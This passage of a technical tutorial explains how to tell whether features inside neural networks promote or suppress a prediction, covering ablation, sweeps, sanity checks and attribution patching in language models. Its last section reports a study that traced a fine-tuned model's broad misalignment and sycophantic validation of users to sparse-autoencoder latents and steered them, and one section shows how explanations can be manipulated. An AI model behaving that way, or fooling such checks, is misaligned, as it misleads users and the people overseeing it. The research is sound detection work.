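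Large errors of this kind were common. At about 5–15% of positions in a typical explanation, the gradient was more than 60° away from the directions in which the data can vary, and at about 20–40% it was more than 30° away. To test the correction, the researchers trained each network design 50 times on artificial DNA in which they knew the locations of the important motifs. The correction consistently brought the explanations closer to the known motifs by several measures, and the researchers describe the improvement as substantial. It helped with plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, though the change was sometimes small in individual sequences.

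The experiments concern gradients with respect to the input, but the same geometry applies to pooled activations. The activations of the two matching filters vary only along the line $h_1=h_2$. Removing the part of the gradient perpendicular to this line turns slopes of (3, −1) into (1, 1), so both versions of the classifier get the same explanation.

For most pooled features, nobody knows such an exact constraint in advance. One could instead remove directions in which the activations hardly vary, but this can discard information needed to separate the classes. In the review example, the variance along $h_1-h_2$ is less than a tenth of that along $h_1+h_2$, yet $h_1-h_2$ separates the classes perfectly. Removing only directions in which the data do not vary at all is therefore safer.

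### Filters with several meanings

Some filters respond to several unrelated patterns, like the Yelp filter that detected both "was super intriguing" and "go wrong". We can claim that such a filter promotes a class, but not that each phrase that activates it is more common in that class.

Comparing groups of inputs can hide the same problem. Suppose that a filter responds to motif A in 100 sequences with an average outcome of 8, and to motif B in 50 sequences with an average outcome of 4. Sequences that activate the filter average 6.7, and those that don't average 6, so the filter seems to raise the outcome. That conclusion would be wrong for motif B, because sequences with B average less than those that don't activate the filter.

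Zeng and colleagues attribute the low-quality and less varied motifs in earlier work to such filters, and call this the multifaceted neuron problem. Their tool, NeuronMotif, groups the sequences that activate a filter and extracts a motif from each group. On a network that predicts how long messenger RNA lasts, it found nearly all the motifs that three other methods found, and many more. Two of those methods used gradients, and one of these two applied the correction by Majdandzic and colleagues.

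For text, one can similarly collect the phrases that give a filter its pooled activation, group them by meaning, and compute the slopes and class shares for each group. The slopes may differ between groups because different phrases tend to appear with different other features. If a filter promotes the positive class in two groups but the phrases in one appear mostly in negative reviews, that group is worth examining, because another filter may be offsetting the effect or the network may be misclassifying those reviews.

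## Checking the verdict by changing the feature

The sign of a slope predicts what would happen if a feature changed. One can test this prediction by changing the pooled activation, rerunning the layers above it and recording how much the class probability changes. Researchers call the test ablation when the new value represents the feature's absence.

### Removing a feature

Ablation has three steps. Choose a replacement for the pooled activation, run the upper part of the network with all other activations unchanged, and subtract the old probability from the new one without dropping the sign. With zero as the replacement, the results for input A of the worked network, which has a probability of 0.622, are:

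| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after removal | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Measured change | −0.440 | −0.122 | +0.258 |
| Change predicted by gradient times activation | −0.940 | −0.118 | −(−0.353) = +0.353 |

The predicted and actual changes have the same sign. Removing feature 1 or feature 2 lowers the probability, as it should for promoting features, and removing feature 3 raises it. However, the predicted sizes are wrong, and the one for feature 1 is impossible, since a probability of 0.622 cannot fall by 0.940. The first hidden unit switches off when feature 1 drops below 1, so the logit falls by only 2 instead of the predicted 4. For feature 3, the predicted logit change of 1.5 is exactly right, and the whole error in the predicted probability comes from the curve of the sigmoid.

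The signs can also disagree. Suppose input C has pooled activations of (1.2, 1, 1). Both hidden units are active, the logit is −1.1 and the probability is 0.250. Feature 2 has a logit slope of 0.5, as on input A, so increasing it slightly would raise the probability. But removing it completely also raises the logit to 0 and the probability to 0.5. Both results are correct because the slope only describes the effect of a small change.

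### What to put in its place

Zero is a natural replacement for a text feature after a ReLU, since such a feature is absent from many real sentences. In an image network with average pooling, a feature may never be exactly zero, in which case the layers above were never trained on that value. Using the dataset mean instead avoids this problem but makes the change in probability harder to interpret. Suppose that feature 2 has a mean of 1.5. Replacing its value of 1 on input A with the mean raises the probability from 0.622 to 0.679, because the feature promotes the prediction and the replacement increases its value. As with contributions relative to the mean, the sign of the change alone would wrongly suggest that the feature lowers the prediction.

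Dividing the change in the score by the change in the activation prevents this mistake. It gives 0.113 with the mean as the replacement and 0.122 with zero, both positive. In code, with `score` standing for whichever score one has chosen:

```
with torch.no_grad():
    changed = h.clone()
    changed[:, k] = value                  # zero, a mean, or other inputs' values
    effect = score(model.head(changed)) - score(model.head(h))
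    slope = effect / (value - h[:, k])     # undefined where nothing changed
```

The third option is to use the feature's value from another input. For example, giving input A the value of feature 1 from input B lowers the probability by 0.440. Repeating this with values from many inputs shows how the result depends on the replacement. The network produces every one of these values itself, but their combination with the other activations may still be unrealistic, especially if two filters normally respond to the same phrase and only one of them changes.

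Removing a feature that is absent from an input does not change the prediction, even if the feature's derivative is nonzero. To test such a feature, one has to insert it, for instance at its median value among the inputs that contain it.

### Features that stand in for each other

Removing features one at a time can miss an effect that several of them share. Suppose that two filters both detect "did n't work", with activations $a$ and $b$, and that the logit for a negative review is $4\min(a+b,1)-2$. When both activations are 1, the logit is 2 and the probability is 0.881. Removing either filter leaves the logit at 2, because the other filter alone keeps $\min(a+b,1)$ at 1. Removing both lowers the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.119. The derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are also zero when both activations are 1, so neither the derivatives nor removing one filter at a time would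 reveal that these filters matter.

The remedy is to remove features in groups. With 300 features there are 44,850 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so it makes sense to start with features whose pooled activations are strongly correlated.

The effects of removing features one at a time also don't sum to the effect of removing them together. On input A, removing feature 2 changes the logit by −0.5 and removing feature 3 changes it by +1.5. These sum to +1, but removing both changes the logit by −0.5. Without feature 2, the second hidden unit is already off, so removing feature 3 has no further effect.

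### Sweeping a feature over its range

A sweep replaces the activation with a series of values instead of one. The range should match what the network produces on real inputs, for example from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the feature's pooled activations. If feature 2 ranges from 0 to 3, its sweeps give these logits:

| Value of feature 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
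| Input A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Input C | 0 | −0.75 | −1.1 | −0.85 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Input B | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −2.25 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Mean of A and B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |

On input A, the logit rises over the whole range. On input C, it falls until feature 2 reaches 0.8 and then rises, which explains why the slope and the ablation disagreed. On input B, it falls until the feature reaches 1.5 and then rises, so the feature suppresses the class at its current value of 1 but would promote it if it were much stronger.

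Averaging the curves gives a partial dependence plot, the kind of plot that *Predicting Legal Proceedings Status* used. Averaging can hide opposite changes. In the last row, the average logit at a value of 3 is the same as at 0, although the logit has risen by 1.5 on A and fallen by 1.5 on B. Separate curves for a few dozen inputs are better for finding mixed features.

*Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (Liu, Zeng and Gifford, 2019) introduces DeepResolve, a method that looks for features with changing signs without using any inputs. It starts from several sets of random values in a hidden layer and repeatedly moves each set in the direction that raises the class's logit, with a penalty on large values. A feature that ends with a positive value in every run promotes the class in all the combinations found, while a feature whose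 sign varies probably depends on other features. The variance of a feature's final value across runs measures this inconsistency. With global pooling, each feature is a single number, so the method applies directly to pooled activations.

Liu and colleagues tested it on artificial DNA sequences classified by a known rule. A sequence was positive only if it contained CAGGTC and exactly one of GCTCAT and CGCTTG. The network learned the rule well. Over ten runs, the filters for GCTCAT and CGCTTG had opposite signs and high inconsistency, while the filters for CAGGTC were consistent, which matches the rule.

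Ordinary gradients did worse in their example. On a negative sequence with all three patterns, the gradients with respect to the DNA letters were negative for all three, including CAGGTC. Liu and colleagues call this incorrect because every positive sequence contains CAGGTC. But a gradient describes small changes to one input, and slightly more CAGGTC might really have lowered the score for that sequence. The example is better evidence that one input can't reveal a general rule than that the gradient was wrong. DeepResolve allows negative activations, which a ReLU never produces, and can find combinations that no real input contains, but it is useful for choosing which features to sweep on real data.

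### What ablations in genomics show about direction

Genomics researchers often ablate filters to learn which DNA or RNA motifs a network relies on. Their experiments differ in how much they reveal about whether a filter raises or lowers the prediction.

Gao, Morini and colleagues (2021), in *A deep learning approach to identify gene targets of a therapeutic*, studied a drug that affects splicing, in which cells cut sections out of RNA and join the remaining pieces, called exons. Their network predicts whether the drug makes cells include a given exon more often, leave it out more often, or neither. To measure a motif's contribution, they set the output of its first-layer filter to zero, ran the test set again, and compared each class's AUC before and after. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a random member of the class gets a higher score than a random non-member. For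 thirteen of the motifs, zeroing the filter changed the AUC by at least 0.05 for at least one class.

A fall in AUC shows that the filter helped to separate the class from the rest, but not whether it raised or lowered the class's score. Suppose that all sequences score 0.5 without a certain filter, so the AUC is 0.5. A filter that raises every member to 0.7 lifts the AUC to 1, and so does a filter that lowers every non-member to 0.3. Removing either one lowers the AUC by 0.5, though the first promotes the class and the second suppresses it. A filter that raised all scores equally would not affect the AUC. The test set also had only 25 examples in the inclusion class, so modest changes in its AUC are uncertain.

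In *Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model*, Pei, Hu and colleagues (2020) used two networks that predict thousands of measurements of how cells package and use DNA. They replaced the output of each of 300 filters with its mean over the test set, and compared the predictions for each measurement before and after. They summarised a filter's global influence as the sum of the squared differences, which discards the sign of each difference. That is reasonable for finding influential filters, since one filter may raise some predictions and lower others.

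Replacing a feature's activations with their mean over all positions doesn't suit a network that takes one maximum over the whole input. For example, the feature map (0.5, 2, 1, 0.3, 0) has a maximum of 2 and a mean of 0.76. Filling the map with 0.76 makes the pooled activation 0.76, far below its usual level. The mean of the pooled activations is a better replacement for such a network.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable prediction models for widespread m6A RNA modification across cell lines*, predict where RNA carries the chemical mark m6A. They remove a filter by setting its parameters to zero, then rank filters by how much their removal affects the predictions. This sets the filter's output to zero if the bias is among those parameters, but if a positive bias remains, the filter has the same positive output everywhere. Recording the signed change in each prediction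 can also show whether the filter raises or lowers it.

| Design | What it shows about direction |
|---|---|
| Change in AUC for a class | Whether the feature helps to separate the class, not whether it promotes or suppresses it |
| Sum of squared changes in the predictions | Nothing |
| Average signed change | The direction on average; opposite effects can cancel |
| Signed change on each input, divided by the change in activation | The direction on each input, for a change of that size |

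The last design gives one number per input, so the rule for promoting, suppressing and mixed features also applies to it. Agreement with the slopes confirms how the network uses the feature, but not that the feature is more common in the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that partial dependence plots and tests that change pixels also assign importance to suppressor variables.

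### Why a contribution cannot replace these tests

Integrated gradients are not, in general, a substitute for changing a feature to find its direction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

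The proof constructs two networks that behave identically near a feature's present value, but in which the feature's contributions have opposite signs. In both, the feature has a value of 2, the baseline is 0, and the logit rises by 1 per unit between 1.5 and 2.5, reaching 1 at the present value. The networks can still differ in their logit at 0. If the logit there is 0 in one network and 3 in the other, the feature contributes 1 − 0 = 1 in the first and 1 − 3 = −2 in the second. One can similarly build two networks in which the feature makes the same contribution, but the logit rises near the present value in one and falls in the other.

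Two assumptions make the construction possible. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the type of network is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple bends elsewhere, and ReLU networks of moderate size are. Now take any rule that uses the contribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

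$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where the two terms are the rates at which the rule correctly recognises each behaviour, in the worst case over all networks in the class. A coin toss achieves equality.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so the paper also gives an average result. For functions $f(x)=ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the contribution and the slope differ in sign more than a quarter of the time. For example, suppose $n=2$, $a=1$, and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The slope at 1 is +1, but the contribution is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. The result holds if the baseline values average zero, a condition the proposition in the main text leaves out. With a single baseline of 0.9 and $n=2$, the signs differ for only about 1% of the functions.

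They also trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets, five of them tables of measurements and three of them images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded whether increasing it gave a higher average output than decreasing it. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted this little better than chance on almost every dataset. Plain gradients did much better than chance on some of the tables, but no method did on the images. The features in the images were single pixels, which makes this a harder test than changing a pooled feature. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that gradients worked better on tables because those networks were simpler. If so, gradients may also work fairly well for the one or two layers above a pooled layer, though they didn't test this.

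These theorems rule out treating the sign of integrated gradients as a general guide to what happens when the feature increases. They do not count against using a slope's sign for a small enough change, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether such a change matters. The theorems also do not rule out gradient times activation, which is not complete in general and has the same sign as the slope for a ReLU feature that is present.

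For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly, which is what a sweep does. They calculate that about 20,000 random evaluations are enough to detect, with more than 90% probability, whether small changes to ten features together can move the output by 1%. Under the same assumptions, their formula gives five evaluations for a single feature. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so sweeping one pooled feature takes few evaluations, while searching all combinations of features is infeasible.

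### Testing the method by randomising weights

An explanation of a network should change if the network's weights do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the trained weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

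The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the signs were kept. Heatmaps of absolute values still resembled the originals after several layers had been given random weights, and the outline of a bird remained visible. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The signs depended on what the network had learned, while the outline came mostly from the input image.

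In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradients again differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. The signs of integrated gradients and gradient times input changed noticeably, but the shape of the input was still easy to see in both.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later questioned whether the randomisation test can rank methods. They proved that pure noise does extremely well on the test, because two unrelated noise patterns are never similar. They also pointed out that features with large activations tend to remain influential when the layers above them have random weights, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. In networks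 with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, even the outputs can stay similar. When they covered image regions with blurred patches to see which ones mattered, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients, whereas the randomisation test ranks plain gradients higher.

Binder and colleagues also object that the original tests ignored signs, and cite a finding that integrated gradients passes when the signs are kept. The objection is only partly fair, since Adebayo and colleagues reported rank correlations both with and without absolute values. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that all the methods it tested that don't modify gradients in the backward pass react to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation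 also passed on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image network but reports absolute correlations, which cannot distinguish a reversed map from an unchanged one. For pooled features, it is better to randomize only the weights in the upper part of the network, recompute the signed slopes on the same inputs and correlate them with the originals. The correlation should be near zero. If it stays high and no skip connection explains it, the code may be returning activations instead of slopes. A low correlation rules out only this kind of error, since random noise would also produce one.

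A planted feature is a stricter test because the right answer is known. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four pictures in a grid and cut the connections between each picture and the class scores of the others. Any importance that a method gives to a disconnected picture is an error, and some methods make this error. They also found that apparent differences between some methods vanished when they applied the methods at the same layer. One can run the same kind of test at the pooled layer by setting all weights leading out of one feature to zero, which must make its slope exactly zero. Connecting that feature only to the class's logit, with a weight of +1, should then give a log-odds slope of +1.

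### Slopes that someone has manipulated

Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues that shows how to manipulate explanations, for example by changing the input. In the SmoothGrad example, lowering feature 1 of the worked network from 1.05 to 0.95 reversed the sign of feature 2's slope but changed the probability by only 0.015. Someone who can edit the input slightly can therefore choose which verdict a single slope gives.

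Changing the network can also make the derivative misleading. The altered image classifier described earlier had misleading logit gradients, but differentiating the probability instead removes the problem. Adding the small oscillating function that Srinivas and Fleuret described can make the derivative misleading for any score. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,h_k)$ to a logit that rises by 2 per unit of feature $k$ makes the slope swing between −8 and 12, but changes the logit by at most 0.001.

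A finite difference with a tiny step would confirm the false slope, because the added function really has that slope. A larger step reveals the problem, because the function can change the difference between two logits by at most 0.002, so with a step of 0.1 it changes the measured slope by at most 0.02. Comparing several step sizes helps detect both deliberate manipulation and accidental noise.

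Ablation can also mislead, because a network could behave differently whenever a feature has a value that real inputs never produce, such as exactly zero in some image networks. Replacing the feature's value with one from a real input makes this harder to exploit.

### Training the network again

All the checks so far concern one trained network. A claim such as "phrases like this count towards a negative verdict in networks of this kind" also requires retraining the network from different random starting weights. *Signal or noise* compared heatmaps from electrocardiogram classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All the classifiers performed well, but the average correlation between their heatmaps was only 0.52. The average was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, which is a simple task.

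Heatmaps are easy to compare across networks because position 100 of a recording is the same for every network. The signs of pooled features can't be compared by feature number, because feature 17 in one network is unrelated to feature 17 in another. Random starting weights determine which filter learns which pattern, and reordering the filters together with their outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged.

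To match them, one can run both networks on the same held-out inputs and correlate their pooled activations:

```
a = (h1 - h1.mean(0)) / h1.std(0)
b = (h2 - h2.mean(0)) / h2.std(0)
corr = a.T @ b / (len(h1) - 1)      # rows: network 1; columns: network 2
strength, partner = corr.max(1)
```

Features that never vary have to be removed first because their standard deviation is zero. A feature's scale doesn't affect its correlations. Pairs with a weak correlation, say below 0.8, should count as unmatched and be left out of the comparison. This code can give two features the same partner, so a strict one-to-one matching needs an assignment algorithm.

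Gao and colleagues trained their splicing network 1,000 more times and found that its ten most important filters had an average squared correlation of 0.55 with filters in the new networks. The networks therefore tended to find similar motifs, but this doesn't show that a motif changed the prediction in the same direction in each one. Squaring also removes the correlation's sign, so opposite filters would score as high as matching ones.

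Matched features can differ in sign even when a phrase has the same joint effect in both networks, because the networks may divide that effect differently among the filters that respond to the phrase. One should compare the joint slope of these filters before concluding that the phrase affects the two networks' predictions differently.

### A checklist

The following table lists the main ways in which a verdict can fail.

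| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sign error in the code, or the wrong class | Slopes have the opposite sign to measured changes on nearly every input | Finite difference; one obvious example of each class |
| Single logit used with a softmax | The logit and the log-odds have slopes of opposite sign | Differentiate the log-odds |
| Saturation | The slope is near zero, but a large change in the feature matters | Ablation and a sweep |
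| Feature just past a threshold | Gradient times activation is much larger than the effect of removal | Ablation, measured in logits |
| Redundant features | Removing either feature does nothing | Remove correlated features together |
| Mixed feature | The mean slope is small, but the mean absolute slope is large | Count signs; sweep several inputs separately |
| Direction that holds only nearby | The score turns within the feature's observed range | Sweep |
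| Contribution mistaken for direction | Integrated gradients and the slope differ in sign | Raise the feature slightly; try another baseline |
| Unrealistic replacement | The direction changes with the replacement value | Repeat with values from real inputs |
| Manipulated or noisy slope | Small and large steps give different signs | Finite differences with several step sizes; small changes to the input |
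| Explanation that ignores the weights | Signed slopes survive random weights in the upper layers | Randomise the weights; plant a feature |
| Feature unrelated to the class | The slope is clear, but the class averages are equal | Compare activations by class |
| Accident of one training run | Matched features in other networks have the opposite sign | Retrain, match features and compare joint slopes |

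A report of the verdict should give the layer, the score, the class, the inputs, the replacement value and the number of trained networks. A complete report might read, "Feature 17, max-pooled and taken after the ReLU, promotes the negative class. Its log-odds slope was positive on 94% of the 2,000 held-out reviews with a nonzero slope, and positive slopes made up 97% of the sum of absolute slopes. Setting the feature to zero lowered the log-odds in 96% of the 700 reviews that contained it. When the feature was increased from 0 to its 99th percentile, the log-odds rose throughout on 91% of reviews. Eight of ten retrained networks had a matching feature, and it promoted the class in all eight."

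## Applying the method to features inside language models

A language model computes a softmax probability for every possible next token, so the same procedure applies to it. But a language model has no pooled layer, and there may be dozens of layers between a feature and the output. The score and the kind of feature therefore have to be different, and the derivative predicts the effects of large changes less reliably.

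### The score and the features

A convenient score is the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome" after "The capital of France is". For single-token answers, this equals the difference between their logits. For longer answers, each answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A positive slope means slightly increasing the feature raises the first answer's probability relative to the second's.

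Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token. These vectors form the residual stream, and each layer reads them and adds to them. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) pass each token's vector through a layer of neurons. A neuron's activation at one token can replace the pooled activation. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as some text filters do, so researchers often use features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead.

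An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the vectors of one layer from a few active parts, called latents. For a vector $x$, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define it as

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes the latents' activations $a$. The function $\sigma$ (not the sigmoid here) keeps them from being negative and leaves most of them at zero. The decoder adds up one direction per latent, each multiplied by its activation. If $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, the chain rule gives the slope of a score $F$ as

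$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}=d_i\cdot\nabla_x F.$$

The encoder sets the latent's current value but does not appear in the slope. Because the reconstruction $\hat x$ never matches $x$ exactly, one adds back the difference $x - \hat x$ and holds it fixed. Otherwise, replacing $x$ with $\hat x$ would itself change the prediction.

In the following code, `resid` holds the layer's vectors, which a hook can record, `W_dec` has one direction per row, and `new` holds the activations that will replace the present ones, `acts`:

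```
score = logp[paris] - logp[rome]
grad = torch.autograd.grad(score, resid)[0]    # one row per token
slopes = grad @ W_dec.T                        # one slope per token and latent
effects = (new - acts) * slopes                # estimated effect of each replacement
```

Each latent has a separate slope at every token. The sum of these slopes is the effect on the prediction, per unit, of raising the latent by the same small amount at every token. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation, so it would ignore other activations that later layers use.

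Looking only at the last token can also miss a latent's effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares gradients with a regression that predicts the answer's log-probability from a latent's activation at the last token. In GPT-2 and two of Google's Gemma models, about a third of the latents examined had a noticeable effect according to the gradient but almost none according to the regression. Nearly all of these were never active at the last token.

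### Attribution patching

Researchers often ablate a component of a language model by activation patching, which replaces its activation with the value from a contrasting prompt. If $a$ is the present value and $a'$ the replacement, the effect is $F(a')-F(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$F(a')-F(a)\approx(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

This estimate is called attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models in 2022. When the replacement value is zero, the estimate equals gradient times activation with the sign reversed.

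The main advantage of attribution patching is speed. Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these activations with two forward passes and one backward pass.

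Suppose that the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the contrasting prompt is "The capital of Italy is". The score is the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". With invented numbers for three latents, the estimates are:

| Latent and token | Present value | Replacement | Slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at "France" | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| A at "is" | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
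| B at "France" | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| C at "is" | 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

As with other contributions, the slope shows whether a latent promotes or suppresses "Paris". Latent A promotes it at one token and suppresses it at the other. Replacing latent A at both tokens has an estimated effect of −1.8, mostly because the replacement removes the latent where it promotes "Paris". Latent B also has an estimate of −1.8, but it suppresses "Paris" and the replacement introduces it. Latent C suppresses "Paris" too, but its estimate is positive because the replacement weakens it.

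The sign of the score also depends on the order of the prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered prompt and takes the gradient on the altered prompt. A feature that promotes the right answer and is stronger in the original prompt then gets a positive score, whereas latent A, discussed above, gets a negative one.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

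Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturated attention. An attention head weights the tokens it reads with a softmax over match scores, so if only one token's score varies, that token's weight is a sigmoid of its score.

For example, a match score of 6 gives an attention weight of 0.9975 and a slope of only 0.0025. If the replacement lowers the match score to −2, the weight falls by 0.878, but the gradient predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. If the model's output score rises by 3 per unit of attention weight, the actual effect is −2.63 and the estimated effect is −0.06, which has the right sign but makes the component look unimportant.

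The correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In the example, it gives 3 × (−0.878) = −2.63, which is the right answer. Doing this for all of a model's attention heads takes less computation than two forward passes.

The second problem is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose a replacement changes the score by +2.0 directly and by −1.9 indirectly, for a total of +0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate is +0.005, a twentieth of the true value. With a 10% overstatement, the estimate is −0.09, which has the wrong sign.

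Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by setting the gradient through one layer to zero, recalculating all the estimates, and repeating this for every layer. They then average the absolute values of the results. This method, GradDrop, finds components that cancellation hides, but taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect. Patching the components it finds then shows whether they raise or lower the score.

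Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\*, which combines the two corrections, for single pairs of prompts. For neurons studied over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching, because cancellation depends on the prompt and averaging reduces the benefit of GradDrop. They also advise actually patching the highest-ranked components. This reveals overestimates but not underestimates, so they patch random subsets of the remaining components to bound how large a missed effect could be.

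### Corrections since AtP\*

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation in *RelP*. Their rules treat attention weights and the scale of each normalisation layer as constants. They compared their estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to name the person who received an object. For MLP layer outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

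RelP's coefficients, however, are not derivatives and can have the opposite sign. Many language models use an activation function called SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is again the sigmoid. RelP treats the factor $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, so at $x=-2$ its coefficient is 0.119, while the true slope is −0.091. Replacing −2 with zero raises the function by 0.238. RelP predicts this change exactly, whereas the gradient predicts a fall of 0.18. The gradient is more accurate for a small increase from −2, which does lower the function.

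Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a single activation that changes by $\delta=a'-a$, the estimate becomes

$$\delta\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial a^2}.$$

A second backward pass computes the new term. The measured curvature came mainly from the later layers. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it.

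The reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. If the first term is −0.10 and the second is +0.15, the score is 1.5 and the corrected estimate is +0.05, so the sign changes. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half scored above a threshold of 0.3. But only 36% of the estimates above the threshold were that inaccurate, so a high score is a reason to patch the component but doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong.

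When the replacement is far from the present value, the second-order estimate can overshoot. Zhang and Wang then divide the change into steps and correct each one. The following errors are averages over the five components with the largest real effects, as percentages of the range of real effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
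| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, naming the recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction nearly eliminates the error in some cases, but it hardly helps with factual recall in Gemma, and a single step makes the estimates for Pythia much worse.

A third approach uses measured errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors of many components on the same prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components and add the median error to the estimates for the components they have not patched. They use the remaining time to patch the components with the largest estimates. On neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the error by 17%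 to 26% compared with using the same total time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

Errors also recur across prompts. On factual recall, Zhang and colleagues used a few earlier prompts to correct the estimate of each attention head's average effect, which reduced its error by 75% to 79%. Such corrections can change the sign of a weak feature. For example, adding a median error of −0.03 changes an estimate of +0.02 to −0.01. Anyone reporting the direction of a feature with such a small effect should patch it first.

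### Latents behind misaligned answers

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used signed attribution at OpenAI to find latents that push a model towards unwanted behaviour. Their first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had then become misaligned more broadly. They sampled 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable response to the same prompt. They also collected 148 pairs for a second model, which sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

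For latent $i$ at prompt token $t$, their attribution is

$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t-\bar x)\cdot d_i\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the answer's loss and $\bar x$ is the average activation vector over many prompts. The minus sign is there because a lower loss means a more probable answer. They averaged the attributions over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the value for the acceptable answer from the value for the misaligned one, and averaged over pairs. Both answers follow the same prompt, so $x_t$ is identical for the two. The subtraction is therefore equivalent to differentiating the difference between the answers' log-probabilities.

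Like other contributions measured from a mean, a latent's attribution can be positive even if the latent suppresses the misaligned answer. This happens when the latent's activation is below its average.

To check the results, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences and steered with each one, adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction while the model writes. They steered the misaligned models away from the behaviour and separate, aligned models towards it. In the first study, GPT-5 graded the answers. They also steered with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned and aligned models, for comparison. In both studies, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

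The same latent ranked first in both studies. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent in either list. It was most active on political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, so it is called the "provocative" feature.

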